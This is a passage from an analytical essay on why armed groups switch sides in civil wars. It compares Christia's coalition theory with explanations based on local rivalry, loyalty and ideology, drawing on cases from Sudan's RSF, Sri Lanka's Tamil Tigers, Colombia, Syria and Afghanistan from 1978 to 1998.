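The two best-known defectors of 2026 came from the RSF's Arab base. Ali Rizqallah, known as Saffana, and Al-Nour Al-Goba both belong to the Mahamid, a branch of the Rizeigat. The RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, is also Rizeigat. The army negotiated with Al-Goba through Musa Hilal, a fellow Mahamid and Dagalo's old rival among Darfur's Arabs. Al-Goba had served under Hilal in earlier conflicts.

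These men left a side that was losing nationally but had just won in Darfur. The RSF lost the capital and the centre of the country in early 2025, then consolidated its control of Darfur in October 2025 after a long siege of El-Fasher. According to The New Arab, Al-Goba played a significant role in the siege as commander of five RSF units in North Darfur. ACLED's data show fighting among RSF allies increasing from that point. In Darfur at least, the partners fell out after a victory, as Christia would expect when weaker members no longer need a strong ally and have begun to fear it.

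ACLED puts more weight on money. The RSF had attracted local militias with a share of what it took, and the territory it still held was poorer than the territory it had lost. Militias began to kidnap traders for ransom in West Kordofan and South Darfur. Fighters from outside the ruling Rizeigat complained that they received fewer weapons and worse medical treatment. On this account, the RSF's allies were competing over shrinking spoils, and the army could offer the losers amnesty, a rank and pay. The New Arab also mentions personal ambition and describes Darfur's Arab communities as competing for military ranks, land and political power.

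Such rivalries are much older than the RSF's present troubles. Flint's *The Other War* describes earlier battles among Darfur's Arab groups, in which kinsmen from Chad reinforced both sides. Tribal leaders on each side accused Khartoum of encouraging the fighting, if only by failing to stop it. The government's use of Hilal to reach his former subordinate follows a familiar method.

A local grievance does not guarantee a switch. In West Kordofan in January 2026, the RSF killed the chief of the Falaita branch of the Misseriya. His two sons had already been tortured and killed for refusing to conscript their people. Yet ACLED describes clashes and disputes there without reporting a large Misseriya defection to the army. Access to a patron may determine whether a group switches. Al-Goba had Hilal to negotiate for him, while a group deep in RSF territory would have had to survive until the army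 arrived.

#### The defections since June

allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that Fares El Nour, an adviser to Dagalo and a member of the presidential council of the RSF's parallel government, broke with the group in June and went to Saudi Arabia. He brought no fighters to the army. Larger defections followed in August. Anadolu's *Sudan's Army Reports Mass Defections From Rival RSF* (2026) cites the army's count of 300 personnel, including 21 commanders, in one week, and then a group of 318 with four commanders and up to 50 combat vehicles. The army has an interest in reporting large numbers. One of the defectors blamed the RSF's lack of institutions and said his group had chosen the army for the sake of Sudan's unity.

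In October the senior commander Siddiq Ander left, accusing Dagalo of concentrating power in his own family. The RSF's director of counterintelligence, himself a Rizeigat, defected in November, and on 15 November Ahmed Hasab Al-Rasoul, a commander in North Darfur, announced that he was leaving. Edwards (2026), in *Are defections, battlefield losses beginning to unravel Sudan's RSF?*, links these departures, which came as the army was advancing across Kordofan, to tribal divisions and dissatisfaction with the leadership.

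Defectors have good reason to give public motives that suit their new hosts, so their statements about unity or family rule prove little. Outside observers emphasize different causes. Hudson, quoted by ABC News, stresses self-preservation but also calls the RSF a tribal alliance with financial motives and no real political project. Alan Boswell of the International Crisis Group, whose explanation is close to Seymour's, points to the RSF's internal divisions and the resources behind the army's effort to lure commanders away.

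Another, simpler explanation is that armies gain collaborators by taking ground. GSDRC, a research service, summarized work on defection in ethnic wars and concluded that territorial control can lead even initially hostile people to collaborate. That could explain why defections accelerated as the army advanced, whatever the commanders thought of Dagalo. It is a weaker explanation for Al-Goba, who left from a region his own side had recently conquered.

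Christia's theory has trouble explaining why these commanders are joining the stronger side before it can win alone. Africa Confidential's *Defections test the family running the RSF* (2026) says talk of the RSF's collapse is exaggerated, and ABC News reports that the group is still advancing near the Ethiopian border. The army's chief, Abdel-Fattah Burhan, offered an amnesty and places in the armed forces within days of the war's outbreak and renewed the offer in 2026. Nobody outside Sudan enforces it, so the defectors' protection depends on the army continuing to need them. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) has called on the army to hold defecting commanders accountable for serious crimes.

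Christia can partly answer this, because most of these departures are splits, which she attributes to uneven battlefield losses. Africa Confidential reports that disputes inside the RSF include casualties, patronage and local power. Evidence that the defectors' units had suffered heavier losses than the units that stayed would support Christia's explanation. If the defectors had instead received less money or lost a contest for local command, Seymour's explanation would fit better.

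### Telling the two views apart

The disagreement partly depends on how large an area one considers. Replying to Pischedda, Christia says that regional balances of power can become decisive when groups are weak, and that a choice made for regional reasons is still a choice about relative power. On that reading, D's quarrel with E is her theory applied to one district. Pischedda objects that she does not say when groups should switch from weighing power across the whole country to weighing it within a region. Unless one settles this in advance, almost any change of sides will look like balancing at some geographic scale.

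It helps to fix the area first and then compare what each view expects.

| What to observe | If local rivalry and patrons decide | If groups seek the smallest winning coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A switch follows a local quarrel or a new offer, even when national strengths are stable | A switch follows a change in relative power |
| Direction | The group joins whichever side will help it against its rival | The group joins the weaker side, unless the stronger one gives a credible guarantee |
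| A patron cuts its payments | Groups look for another patron | Groups move only if the cut changes relative power |
| Their own side nears victory | Groups stay while it pays and protects them | Weaker members leave or resist |

Payments are the least useful of these tests in practice. Money buys weapons and recruits, so a patron that stops paying usually changes relative power too. Separating the two effects would require a case in which the patron cut a commander's personal income but not his military supplies.

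The Sudanese army's own coalition may provide a better test. It includes Kaikel's men, the Darfur Joint Forces (which have mobilised the Zaghawa community) and now former RSF commanders. The New Arab reports that some of the army's allies have unresolved grievances against RSF commanders implicated in atrocities against their communities. Seymour's theory will better explain the outcome if those allies leave while the war is still undecided, soon after the army gives such a commander a post in their area. Christia's will look stronger if they stay through such appointments and leave only when the army is about to win.

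## The view that loyalty, ideology and followers set limits

Explanations based on coalition size and on local rivalries differ on what a leader gains by switching sides, but both mostly assume his fighters will follow him. Mampilly, in McAllister and colleagues, objects that Christia describes powerful commanders and mindless followers. The fighters he studied in Sri Lanka and southern Sudan decided for themselves whether to accept a new ally, and many refused.

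Some leaders also rule out certain partners. Staniland mentions Ahmad Shah Massoud, who kept fighting the Taliban in Afghanistan while others joined them, and Yugoslavia's communist Partisans, who never allied with the fascist Ustasha.

Christia replies that leaders have wide latitude to manipulate their followers. In her book she makes the stronger claim that the stories leaders tell about their allies cannot prevent any alliance that relative power requires. If she is wrong, some switches that look advantageous in theory will fail.

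### Karuna's break with the Tamil Tigers

The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate Tamil state in the north and east of Sri Lanka. Vinayagamoorthy Muralitharan, known as Colonel Karuna, commanded them in the eastern districts of Batticaloa and Amparai. On 3 March 2004, during a ceasefire with the government, he declared the eastern Tigers independent of the movement's leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, who was based in the north. According to the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror, he complained that no easterner headed any of the movement's 32 departments, although 4,543 eastern Tigers had died in the war. He may also have had personal reasons, since Mapping Militants, a research project, reports that he suspected he was about to lose his command.

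In the Daily Mirror article *Fratricidal conflict between LTTE and Karuna Eastern Tigers*, the journalist D.B.S. Jeyaraj estimates that the Tigers had about 18,000 fighters fit for combat, 7,500 of them from Karuna's two districts. About 5,700 of these were in the east when Karuna broke away, and 1,800 were in the north. He therefore nominally took nearly a third of the movement's fighting strength with him.

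Karuna began losing support at once. Nine senior eastern leaders fled to Prabhakaran, and about 1,000 fighters said they wanted to stay neutral. Karuna let these fighters go, and some 200 of them went north. Prabhakaran meanwhile had most of the easterners in the north screened for loyalty and formed special units from those willing to fight Karuna. He did not want to send northerners, because a war between north and east might have turned the whole east against him.

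The attack came on 9 April. The Daily Mirror's *How LTTE's 'Good Friday' attack crushed Karuna's Eastern revolt* (2024) describes how a group of Tigers crossed the Verugal River, saying they wanted to surrender. Some of Karuna's fighters recognised men who had trained them and welcomed the group, who then opened fire. At least 500 of Karuna's fighters surrendered that day. In Amparai more than 350 fled without a fight, and many of the rest rejoined the Tigers.

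Karuna gave up within days of the attack, less than six weeks into his revolt. Parents in the east did not want their children to fight other easterners, who made up 85 to 90 percent of the attacking force, according to the Daily Mirror's *Karuna loses Eastern battle but Prabhakaran loses Eelam war* (2024). He sent 3,500 to 4,000 fighters home and left for the Colombo area with about twenty associates.

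#### Why the fighters left

Mampilly, who was in eastern Sri Lanka at the time, thinks many fighters left Karuna because they saw him as disloyal to the Tamils and disliked his association with the government. But most of them left before he had openly joined the government. He had at first asked for a separate ceasefire agreement. The Tigers did accuse him of conspiring with the government, as well as of corruption and much else, and some of his fighters may have believed the conspiracy charge.

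Fear is another plausible reason. On 25 March the Tigers announced they would treat anyone who opposed action against Karuna as a traitor. Over the next week gunmen wounded a professor and shot dead a parliamentary candidate close to Karuna. Many of Karuna's fighters were also very young, and some had not joined willingly. Human Rights Watch interviewed former members of his force and found none who wanted to return to the Tigers. One of them expected trouble from each group if she joined the other, and people in her position were loyal to neither leader.

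Mampilly's other case is better evidence of loyalty. Riek Machar's faction in southern Sudan did take weapons from the government it had been fighting. Mampilly reports, without giving figures, that substantial numbers of its fighters left in protest, even though they could see the tactical reasons for the deal, and that many non-Dinka southerners stayed with the SPLA.

#### What the split did to the war

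Karuna's remaining followers turned to the government mainly after the Tigers began to hunt them. Several of his senior deputies had gone back to Prabhakaran on a promise of safety, but Prabhakaran had them killed. Hundreds of fighters then took refuge in army camps. Staniland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, calls this "fratricidal flipping" and tests the idea on several wars, including Sri Lanka's.

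The survivors formed a new armed group that helped the army retake the east. By 2007 the Tigers held no territory there, and two years later the government destroyed them. Human Rights Watch calls the split a significant blow, in which the Tigers lost several thousand fighters, influence in much of the east and a major source of recruits. The split may also have encouraged the army's leaders to think they could win.

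Karuna's old side lost far more fighters than his new side gained, because most of his force went home. The usual assumption that one side gains whatever the other loses therefore exaggerates what a defecting commander can deliver.

Christia sees no contradiction with her theory. Easterners had suffered heavier casualties than northerners, and she expects groups to split when losses fall unevenly. She adds that objections from some of the rank and file do not undermine her account of when realignments occur. Her answer explains the cause of the split well but is less convincing about the result, because her theory depends on a group's strength moving with its leader.

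### Which fighters are willing to change sides

Oppenheim and colleagues' survey of former Colombian guerrillas helps show which followers a leader could hope to bring with him. The sample included 506 who had gone home, 27 who had joined the paramilitaries and 49 whom the army had captured. The captured fighters represented those who remained loyal, on the assumption that capture was largely a matter of luck.

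Guerrillas who joined for ideological reasons were nearly 85 percent less likely to switch sides than those who joined for other reasons. Those who joined out of economic need were 3.8 times as likely to switch as the others. Neither motive clearly affected whether guerrillas went home. When the army was pressing hard, ideological recruits became even less likely to switch, while economic recruits became more likely to.

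What a group does after recruiting people also affects whether they stay. Economic recruits who had attended political meetings were less likely to leave in either way. Ideological recruits were more likely to leave, even for the enemy, if their unit had taken goods by force from the peasants it was supposed to be defending. Oppenheim and colleagues suggest that these recruits want to punish the comrades who betrayed the cause. A leader who wants to take believers with him may therefore do best to argue that the old group has abandoned its principles. Karuna made this kind of argument when he complained about the treatment of easterners.

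These results rest on small numbers. Only 14 percent of the sample had joined for ideological reasons, so if the 27 switchers were typical of the sample, about four of them would have been ideological recruits. The finding about peasants rests on even fewer people, because only 6.5 percent of the sample reported such abuse. The guerrillas in the survey were also leaving as individuals, and a fighter who would not join the enemy alone might still do so with his commander and unit.

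Kalyvas (2008), in *Ethnic Defection in Civil War*, gives reasons to doubt that shared ethnicity keeps followers from switching sides. He argues that people fight against organisations claiming to represent their own ethnic group more often than scholars have assumed. The two best predictors of such defection are control of territory and how much violence the insurgents have already used. Territorial control may also explain the timing of the defections in Sudan. Revenge is a strong motive, but ethnic defection also requires an organisation that wants these recruits and can manage them.

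Both predictors fit Sri Lanka. When the Tigers regained control of Amparai, many of Karuna's men there went back to them. Others joined the army after the Tigers had killed their friends. On Kalyvas's account, followers' loyalty to their ethnic group is conditional. But a leader still cannot choose sides freely, because followers who respond to local control and personal losses may refuse to go with him.

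### Ideology among Syria's rebels

Hundreds of rebel groups fought in Syria after 2011, so each had many possible partners. In *Networks of Cooperation*, Gade, Gabbay and colleagues (2019) studied which partners the groups chose. They collected the attack claims that 44 major groups published between July 2012 and June 2015 and looked for joint operations. Thirty-one of the groups had worked with at least one other in the set, which gave 376 links between pairs.

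They scored each group's ideology from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether it described the war as one of Sunnis against Shiites and Alawites; how far it followed Salafism, a puritanical form of Sunni Islam; and whether it wanted to change Syria's borders, for instance by founding a caliphate. They averaged the three scores and measured the distance between each pair of groups.

Each additional unit of ideological distance reduced the likelihood of cooperation by about 14 percent on average, and the effect grew with distance. In a simulation, groups one unit apart were 5 percent less likely to cooperate than groups with the same score, and groups four units apart were 57 percent less likely. Groups in the middle worked with groups at both extremes, but those at opposite extremes seldom worked together. Having the same foreign sponsor made no difference, and the two methods used to test the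 effect of relative strength gave conflicting results.

Gade and colleagues argue that groups' ideologies came before their alliances, and were not adjusted to match allies chosen for their strength. They note that many founders of the main Islamist groups were in prison for Islamist activism before the war began, and that most groups published their charters soon after forming, before they had settled partners. Like-minded groups were also not working together merely because they were neighbours, since Aleppo alone had 22 groups of three ideological types.

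However, the measure relies on what groups chose to publicise. A jihadist group may have been happy to announce a joint attack with other jihadists but less keen to mention help from secular nationalists. Joint attacks are also a much smaller commitment than changing sides, and most of these groups had a common enemy in the government.

The results are compatible with much of Christia's theory. As Gade and colleagues point out, rebels could balance against a stronger side and still prefer like-minded partners. It is harder for her theory to explain why the rebels stayed divided along ideological lines after Russia's intervention in 2015 and the fall of Aleppo in 2016 turned the war sharply against them. *Fratricide in Rebel Movements*, a companion study by the same team (Gade, Hafez and Gabbay 2019), found that ideologically distant groups were also more likely to fight each other. So were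 groups of unequal size, which fits Christia's point about the danger of a stronger partner.

#### The coalition that overthrew Assad

In late November 2024 the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) led several of Syria's older rebel groups in an offensive against the government. President Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow on 8 December. Some of these groups had fought one another repeatedly. Schwab asks how they came to win together in *Armed Group Constellations in Multiparty Civil Wars*.

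She argues that groups with shared goals and similar ideologies tend to cooperate over wide areas and in several fields, such as fighting, governing and settling disputes. Groups that share only a tactical interest keep their cooperation local, as Kurdish forces and Free Syrian Army units did in two neighbourhoods of Aleppo. ISIS and various other Islamist groups fell between these cases because their goals and beliefs overlapped only in part. Their cooperation gave way to lasting enmity in 2014.

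HTS was ideologically close to other Islamist groups, and one of them, Ahrar al-Sham, connected it to Free Syrian Army factions with more distant views. Groups in the middle of the spectrum played a similar role in the earlier data. But similar beliefs also made the groups rivals, because they competed over how to govern the territory they held. HTS gradually absorbed many of its partners, not always with their consent. Ideology may have made the coalition possible, but pressure from HTS also helped hold it together.

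Evidence from other wars suggests that Syria is not unique. *Rebel Constituencies and Civil War Alliances* (Balcells, Chen and Pischedda, 2022) examined multiparty civil wars between 1946 and 2015 and found that groups appealing to the same ideological constituency were more likely to ally. Groups from the same ethnic community have a similar reason to cooperate, but their higher risk of fighting each other offsets it.

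### Is the identity theory a straw man?

Mampilly and Staniland both accuse Christia of refuting a straw man, but for different reasons. Mampilly notes that the idea of befriending an enemy's enemy goes back at least to the *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on statecraft, and that most modern scholars already treat identity as something leaders use. Staniland found that almost none of the works Christia cites predict alliances from how similar two groups are.

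In her reply, Christia names Roger Petersen as well as Posen and Kaufmann. Petersen argues that identities become fixed at the start of a war and influence whom people will work with. She also names Staniland himself, who has argued that ties formed before a war make it hard to build organisations across communities. Four years before her book appeared, Kalyvas also complained that research on civil wars tended to treat ethnic groups as single actors with fixed identities.

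Christia is therefore right that the assumption was common but, as Staniland points out, few scholars had used it to predict alliances. The dispute matters because Christia's evidence does not rule out the more modest claim that some partners are less acceptable than others, and the Syrian results support that claim.

Staniland also asks why identity should matter inside groups if it hardly matters between them. Christia answers with her point about trust and institutions, and adds that her theory does not try to explain how groups form. But in eastern Sri Lanka the boundary of the group was in dispute, and each fighter had to decide whether he owed his first loyalty to the Tigers or to the Tamils of the east.

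### When the group does not follow

The earlier example of A, B and C, with 45, 30 and 25 percent of the fighting strength, shows how much this can matter. Suppose C is allied with A and its leader decides to join B, as Christia would advise. If all his fighters follow him, B and C have 55 percent and A has 45. But if a fifth of them refuse and stay with A, each side has 50 percent. If those who refuse go home instead, the new alliance loses its advantage once two-fifths of C's fighters have left.

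A move in the other direction is much safer. If C's leader leaves B for A, the new alliance is ahead as long as more than a fifth of his fighters follow him. So a leader who doubts that his fighters will follow him has a reason to prefer a partner who can win without them, which is the opposite of what the size principle recommends.

That choice is also dangerous, since a leader who arrives with few fighters has little bargaining power or protection. Karuna reached Colombo with about twenty people and depended on the state for his safety. He became the leader of the new eastern group, but government intelligence officers found his deputy easier to deal with and helped the deputy replace him.

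Leaders can usually foresee some of this, and those who expect a mutiny will probably not switch sides. A count of alliance changes leaves out these decisions, so the high rates that Christia reports cannot show how often leaders wanted to switch but did not dare.

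## Afghanistan, 1978 to 1998

Afghanistan had two civil wars in this period. In the first, Islamic guerrillas known as the mujahedin fought a communist government, which had the support of Soviet troops from the end of 1979 to February 1989 and fell in April 1992. In the second, the victors fought one another and later the Taliban, who held about 90 percent of the country by the end of 1998. Christia developed her theory from the second war and the war in Bosnia, then tested it on the first Afghan war. A theory is likely to fit the cases it was developed from, so the exceptions in the second war deserve particular attention.

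Christia (2012), in *The Afghan Intra-Mujahedin War, 1992–1998*, measured relative power by digitising declassified Soviet maps and tracing how much territory each alliance held over time. She also interviewed warlords and used Taliban decrees, American diplomatic cables and the testimony of Afghan prisoners at Guantánamo. The leaders judged power in a similar way, according to Lynch (2010) in *Switching Sides*, a US Army War College paper that draws heavily on Christia's doctoral research. They looked at territory won or lost, the population they could recruit from, and reports of each side's arms and supplies. Territory alone can be a misleading measure of power, because much of Afghanistan is mountain or desert and every leader valued Kabul more than several provinces.

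### Defections in the war against the communists

The communists took power in a coup in April 1978. The army's leaders obeyed three communist rulers in under two years, but many of their men did not.

Whole units left mainly when the government looked weak. In March 1979 the 17th Division deserted en masse during violent demonstrations in Herat, and a brigade in Kunar province revolted in August. By the end of the year the army had lost about 40,000 men, or 40 percent of its strength, to desertion and defection. Unit defections nearly stopped after the Soviet army arrived. Lynch finds one in 1981 and none in 1982, but warns that the records are limited. On 16 February 1989, the day after the Soviet withdrawal ended, three regiments in the north-east defected, and much of their equipment went to the guerrilla commander Ahmad Shah Massoud.

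This timing fits any theory based on relative power. But individual soldiers left even when the government's side was at its strongest, at a rate of about 10,000 a year throughout the Soviet occupation. Many were conscripts whom press-gangs had rounded up.

By the end of 1983, the guerrillas consisted of 150 to 200 local factions. Over time these factions attached themselves to seven larger parties based in Peshawar, Pakistan, which handed out money and weapons supplied by Pakistan's intelligence service. Seymour would expect this, since a village commander could use the weapons against his neighbours as well as against the Soviets, and some did. Lynch cites a count of eight factions that fought other guerrillas between 1981 and 1983, usually for territory, even though a far stronger enemy occupied the country.

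Few guerrillas joined the government. One who did, Ismatullah Khan, led 250 men who earned much more than regular soldiers, but Lynch knows of only two units of this kind. Christia could describe the guerrillas' refusal as balancing against the strongest side, but hostility to a foreign army and its atheist allies explains it equally well. In *The Afghan Communist-Mujahedin War, 1978–1989* (2012), Christia raises the objection that this war may be an easy test of her theory, because people can change their ideology more easily than their ethnicity. The parties of the 1980s were also more ethnically mixed than those of the next war.

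### The groups that fought after 1992

| Group | Leaders | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Jamiat-e Islami | Burhanuddin Rabbani, president from 1992, and his commander Massoud | Tajiks |
| Junbish-i Milli | Abdul Rashid Dostum, a former general of the communist government | Uzbeks |
| Hezb-e Islami | Gulbuddin Hekmatyar | Pashtuns |
| Hezb-i Wahdat | Abdul Ali Mazari, then Karim Khalili, with a rival faction under Akbari | Hazaras, who are mostly Shia |
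| Taliban, from 1994 | Mullah Mohammad Omar | Pashtuns of the south |

Human Rights Watch reports that Hekmatyar received most of the military aid that the United States, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia gave the mujahedin in the 1980s. In 1991 the CIA was still sending him weapons, including tanks that American forces had captured in Iraq.

### The changes of alliance in order

The table's last column gives the explanation that best fits each move. "Smallest coalition" means a group left a partner that was becoming too strong, or joined others against the strongest side.

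| Date | Move | Balance of power just before | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1992 | Dostum left the communist government for Massoud and Mazari | The government had lost its Soviet aid | Joining the winner |
| December 1992 | Mazari left Rabbani and Massoud for Hekmatyar | Massoud's side was gaining power in Kabul | Smallest coalition |
| January 1994 | Dostum left Rabbani and Massoud for Hekmatyar | Rabbani's side held the presidency and resisted attacks on Kabul | Smallest coalition |
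| May 1994 | Akbari's faction left Mazari for Rabbani | Three of the four main groups opposed Rabbani | Neither |
| From November 1994 | Pashtun commanders, including many of Hekmatyar's, joined the Taliban | The Taliban were overrunning the south | Joining the winner |
| March 1995 | Mazari made a deal with the Taliban | The Taliban had driven off Hekmatyar, and Massoud was attacking Mazari | Neither |
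| April 1996 | Hekmatyar joined Rabbani | The Taliban were besieging Kabul | Neither fully |
| Autumn 1996 | Dostum and the reunited Hazaras rejoined Massoud | The Taliban had just taken Kabul | Smallest coalition |
| May 1997 | Abdul Malik Pahlawan overthrew Dostum and joined the Taliban | The Taliban held Kabul and most of the country | Joining the winner |
| Days later | Malik turned on the Taliban | They had only a few thousand men in the north | Smallest coalition |
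| 1998 | Akbari joined the Taliban | They had taken Mazar-i-Sharif and were advancing on the Hazaras' mountains | Joining the winner |

The coalition of April 1992 broke up as soon as it had won, as Riker would have expected. *Post-Cold War State Disintegration* describes fighting between rival parties and ethnic groups in Kabul before the new interim government had arrived. By August more than 500,000 people had fled the city, and by November some observers estimated that at least 4,000 people had died.

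Dostum resented having no formal role in the new government, because he believed his defection had been both necessary and sufficient for the communists' fall. He had helped others win and they kept most of the spoils, which is what Christia says a weaker partner should fear. He nevertheless waited until January 1994 to change sides.

Mazari left much sooner. Military Wiki dates his party's alliance with Hekmatyar to December 1992, after months of open conflict between Hazaras and Tajiks in Kabul. Pashtuns had oppressed the Hazaras for generations, so the alliance is one of Christia's best examples against the view that identity decides alliances. It is less clear that Mazari was joining the weaker side. Hekmatyar was the most powerful Pashtun leader and had a large stock of foreign weapons, so one could have argued in 1992 that he was as strong as Massoud. Seymour's explanation also fits,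 because Mazari's men had been fighting their own allies for control of parts of the city.

After Dostum's move in 1994, three of the four main groups were on the same side, but they failed to take Kabul. Either Massoud had more than a quarter of the country's military strength or his opponents coordinated badly. Adding up the strength of allies who do not trust each other probably exaggerates what they can do together. Akbari left the larger coalition for the besieged government, although a faction leader who expected that coalition to win would have stayed. A quarrel over the leadership of the Hazara party probably explains his choice better than the size of either coalition.

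Hekmatyar's return in 1996 is odd for a different reason, because Rabbani made him prime minister when he had only a small army. Under Gamson's rule, he would have received a similarly small share of office. Rabbani may have hoped that a well-known Pashtun would bring in others, which would mean that identity affected a partner's share of office even if it did not dictate alliances. Hekmatyar's own motive was ordinary balancing, since the Taliban had taken most of his fighters, equipment and territory and now threatened to destroy him. He entered Kabul in June for the first time in fifteen years, and the city fell three months later.

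By the table's count, four moves fit the smallest winning coalition and four fit joining the winner. Christia expects groups to join a side that is about to win outright, so not all of the second four count against her theory. The Taliban were arguably about to win by 1998. But in 1994 they held only part of the south, and in 1997 they could still lose a whole army in the north, so the commanders who joined them in those years were guessing that they would win.

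### Mazari's deal with the Taliban

In February 1995 the Taliban drove Hekmatyar from his base south of Kabul. This left Mazari's force in the west of the city without an ally, between the Taliban and Massoud. Massoud attacked it in early March, and Mazari then agreed to let the Taliban take over his front lines and heavy weapons.

The agreement lasted only days. Some of Mazari's men would not give up their arms, and Massoud's troops soon pushed the Taliban out of the city with heavy losses. Mazari died in Taliban custody around 13 March. The Taliban said he had seized a guard's weapon on the way to Kandahar, but his followers have always considered his death murder. Lynch writes that the Taliban killed him in a dispute after their defeat.

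Lynch also says Mazari acted because he saw the Taliban's power growing. This looks like joining the expected winner if we consider the whole country, but like balancing if we consider only west Kabul, where Massoud was the stronger force and was about to overrun him. Pischedda complained of this ambiguity, and choosing one area over the other doesn't remove it here. A simpler description is that Mazari took the only partner he had left.

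The Taliban had just lost when Mazari died, so his death does not prove that a strong partner destroys a weak one after victory. They may have believed that he had led them into a trap. He had promised them the obedience of his fighters and could not deliver it, so the weaker side's promise failed first or at about the same time as the stronger side's. The disarmament mattered more than which promise failed first. Once his men had surrendered their heavy weapons, Mazari could not protect himself if the Taliban changed their minds for any reason. A group in his position might do better to keep its arms and offer less, but few strong partners would accept that from a force already close to defeat.

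### Malik's deal with the Taliban

Malik had more to bargain with, because in May 1997 he was a senior commander in Dostum's organisation, which controlled much of the north. He blamed Dostum for the murder of his brother the year before. Lynch also attributes Malik's revolt to bribes and the promise of power. Dostum fled to Turkey, and the Taliban entered Mazar-i-Sharif under a power-sharing deal with Malik.

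According to MIT News, Malik turned against the Taliban two days after they entered the city. The dates usually given are 24 or 25 May for their entry and 28 May for the uprising, a gap of three or four days. The uprising began when the Taliban tried to disarm Hazara fighters in the city, who had made no deal with them. Malik's Uzbeks then joined in, so the decision was not his alone. By then he had learned that his share of power under the Taliban would be the post of deputy foreign minister.

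The Taliban's opponents captured Taliban leaders including the acting foreign minister, Mullah Mohammad Ghaus, according to Military Wiki's *Afghan Civil War (1996–2001 period)*. Human Rights Watch estimates that several thousand Taliban soldiers were killed after the failed attempt to take the city, which lasted from May to July. Their captors reportedly executed about 2,000 of them in Shiberghan and other areas.

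Christia's theory explains why Malik left the Taliban better than why he joined them. Nobody could enforce the power-sharing deal, and the Taliban were far stronger than he was across the country, so by her reasoning he should have refused it. He may have misjudged them. He may also have wanted their help only to remove Dostum, and so needed the alliance for only a few days. Christia would class Dostum's overthrow as a takeover within a group, but her theory does not include a brother's murder as a cause of such takeovers.

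The Taliban made a mistake that the theory does not predict. A strong partner who intends to cheat should wait until the weaker one can no longer fight back. The Taliban were ahead in the country as a whole, but in Mazar-i-Sharif they had a few thousand men among armed Uzbeks and Hazaras, and they began to disarm people at once. Mazari had been unable to fight back, but Malik could retaliate within hours. A partner's protection against the Taliban was the force he still had nearby, and without it a promise from either side was worth little. Malik's conduct shows that strong partners also have reason to fear weak ones.

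Malik's reversal did not save the north for long. The Taliban besieged Mazar-i-Sharif for 23 days in September 1997 and failed again, but they took it in August 1998. Human Rights Watch believes that they killed at least 2,000 people in the city and possibly many more. The killings of Hazara men and boys, who had taken no part in Malik's bargain, appear to have been largely a reprisal for the Taliban deaths of 1997. Hazaras had fought in the uprising, but many of the prisoners had died in Shiberghan, an Uzbek stronghold.

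### Individual commanders

Most of this history concerns a handful of leaders. In *The Theory at the Commander Level in Afghanistan, 1978–1998* (2012), Christia asks whether the commanders below them behaved the same way, since a theory that holds at several levels is more believable. Her data cover commanders' ethnicity, language, education and sources of influence, the largest number of fighters each led, and how well he fought. She also records who signed protocols, presumably the local truces that the communist government offered, and whether rivalries between commanders were consistent.

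Pischedda, in McAllister and colleagues, accepts that these data show the same logic applying at the lower level, and calls this use of the data especially innovative. The data do help to counter the view that Christia describes only the manoeuvres of a few famous warlords. But the size principle cannot apply to a commander in quite the same way. One former mujahedin commander, whom Lynch calls Mohammed, was leading 730 men for the Taliban in 2001. That would have been less than 3 percent of the 25,000 fighters the Taliban had in 1996. A commander with so few men could not expect his choice to decide which national coalition was large enough to win, or expect to gain much in Kabul if his side won.

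However, Mohammed could change the outcome on his own stretch of the front. He had joined the Taliban because he thought they would win, according to an officer on the other side. In November 2001 he took his men back across the line north of Kabul in return for a promised $500,000. Lynch believes that his defection, together with American air power, helped open the way to the capital. Mohammed seems to have joined the side he expected to win both times, and to have been influenced by money as well.

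Other commanders had to consider local enemies. *Afghanistan*, a report on the country's refugees, describes repeated attacks by Dostum's forces on a Massoud-backed council of former mujahedin near Kunduz. In such a place, a commander could judge relative power by the strength of nearby rivals. Evidence about commanders can therefore support the claim that power matters, with which Seymour would agree, without supporting the claim that groups seek the smallest winning coalition.

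### The Taliban's advance

The Taliban captured Kandahar in November 1994 with the help of local leaders such as Mullah Naqib, of the Alokozai tribe, and Bashir Noorzai. Hekmatyar's fighters then began to join the Taliban, bringing their equipment. *Tribes and Warlords in Southern Afghanistan* helps explain why they switched so quickly. Followers in the Pashtun south expected rewards and security from a commander and might leave him overnight for another who offered more, and a movement that kept winning could provide both.

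Christia argues that years of shifting alliances had kept any one group from becoming dominant, and that this eventually helped the Taliban persuade many factions to join them. By the time they reached Kabul, their ranks were full of men who had fought for other groups. Many of these men had joined the movement itself rather than remaining separate allies, which may have spared the Taliban some of the bargaining that had ruined every other coalition.

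Ethnicity had more influence on this stage of the war than on the earlier ones. The Taliban won over Pashtuns first and most easily, and Lynch calls the defection of Hekmatyar's men "ethnic bandwagoning". After Kabul fell, the main Tajik, Uzbek and Hazara groups joined forces against the Taliban. In Christia's favor, these groups had spent four years fighting one another, and Hekmatyar, Malik and Akbari all crossed the ethnic line. Still, someone who knew only each group's ethnicity would have predicted the two sides of late 1996 fairly well.

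#### Why the Taliban held together

Pakistan had backed Hekmatyar for years before it turned to the Taliban. Christia argues that Pakistani support was the key to the Taliban's success. Staniland, in McAllister and colleagues, asks why, if so, the same support failed with Hekmatyar. He thinks the difference lay in the groups themselves. The Taliban could turn money into an army and expand without falling apart, an ability that Christia's theory takes as given.

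According to the theory, the Taliban should also have split after their heavy defeats at Kabul in 1995 and Mazar-i-Sharif in 1997, but they stayed fairly united. They did quarrel. In a decree that Christia prints at the front of her book, Omar orders his followers to stop accusing one another behind their backs and warns that the accusations could destroy them.

The Taliban's rivals had more trouble staying united. *The Missing Ingredient* describes even the more unified mujahedin parties, such as Rabbani's, as internally divided and unable to agree on how to organise the state. Omar had a claim to obedience that Rabbani and Hekmatyar lacked. In April 1996, before 1,200 Pashtun religious leaders, he took the title Commander of the Faithful, which Lynch thinks broadened his support among the southern tribes. Coercion probably also helped hold the Taliban together, at least later. Before Mohammed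 could change sides in 2001, his men had to kill twenty Arab al-Qaeda fighters stationed with them, who would have tried to stop him.

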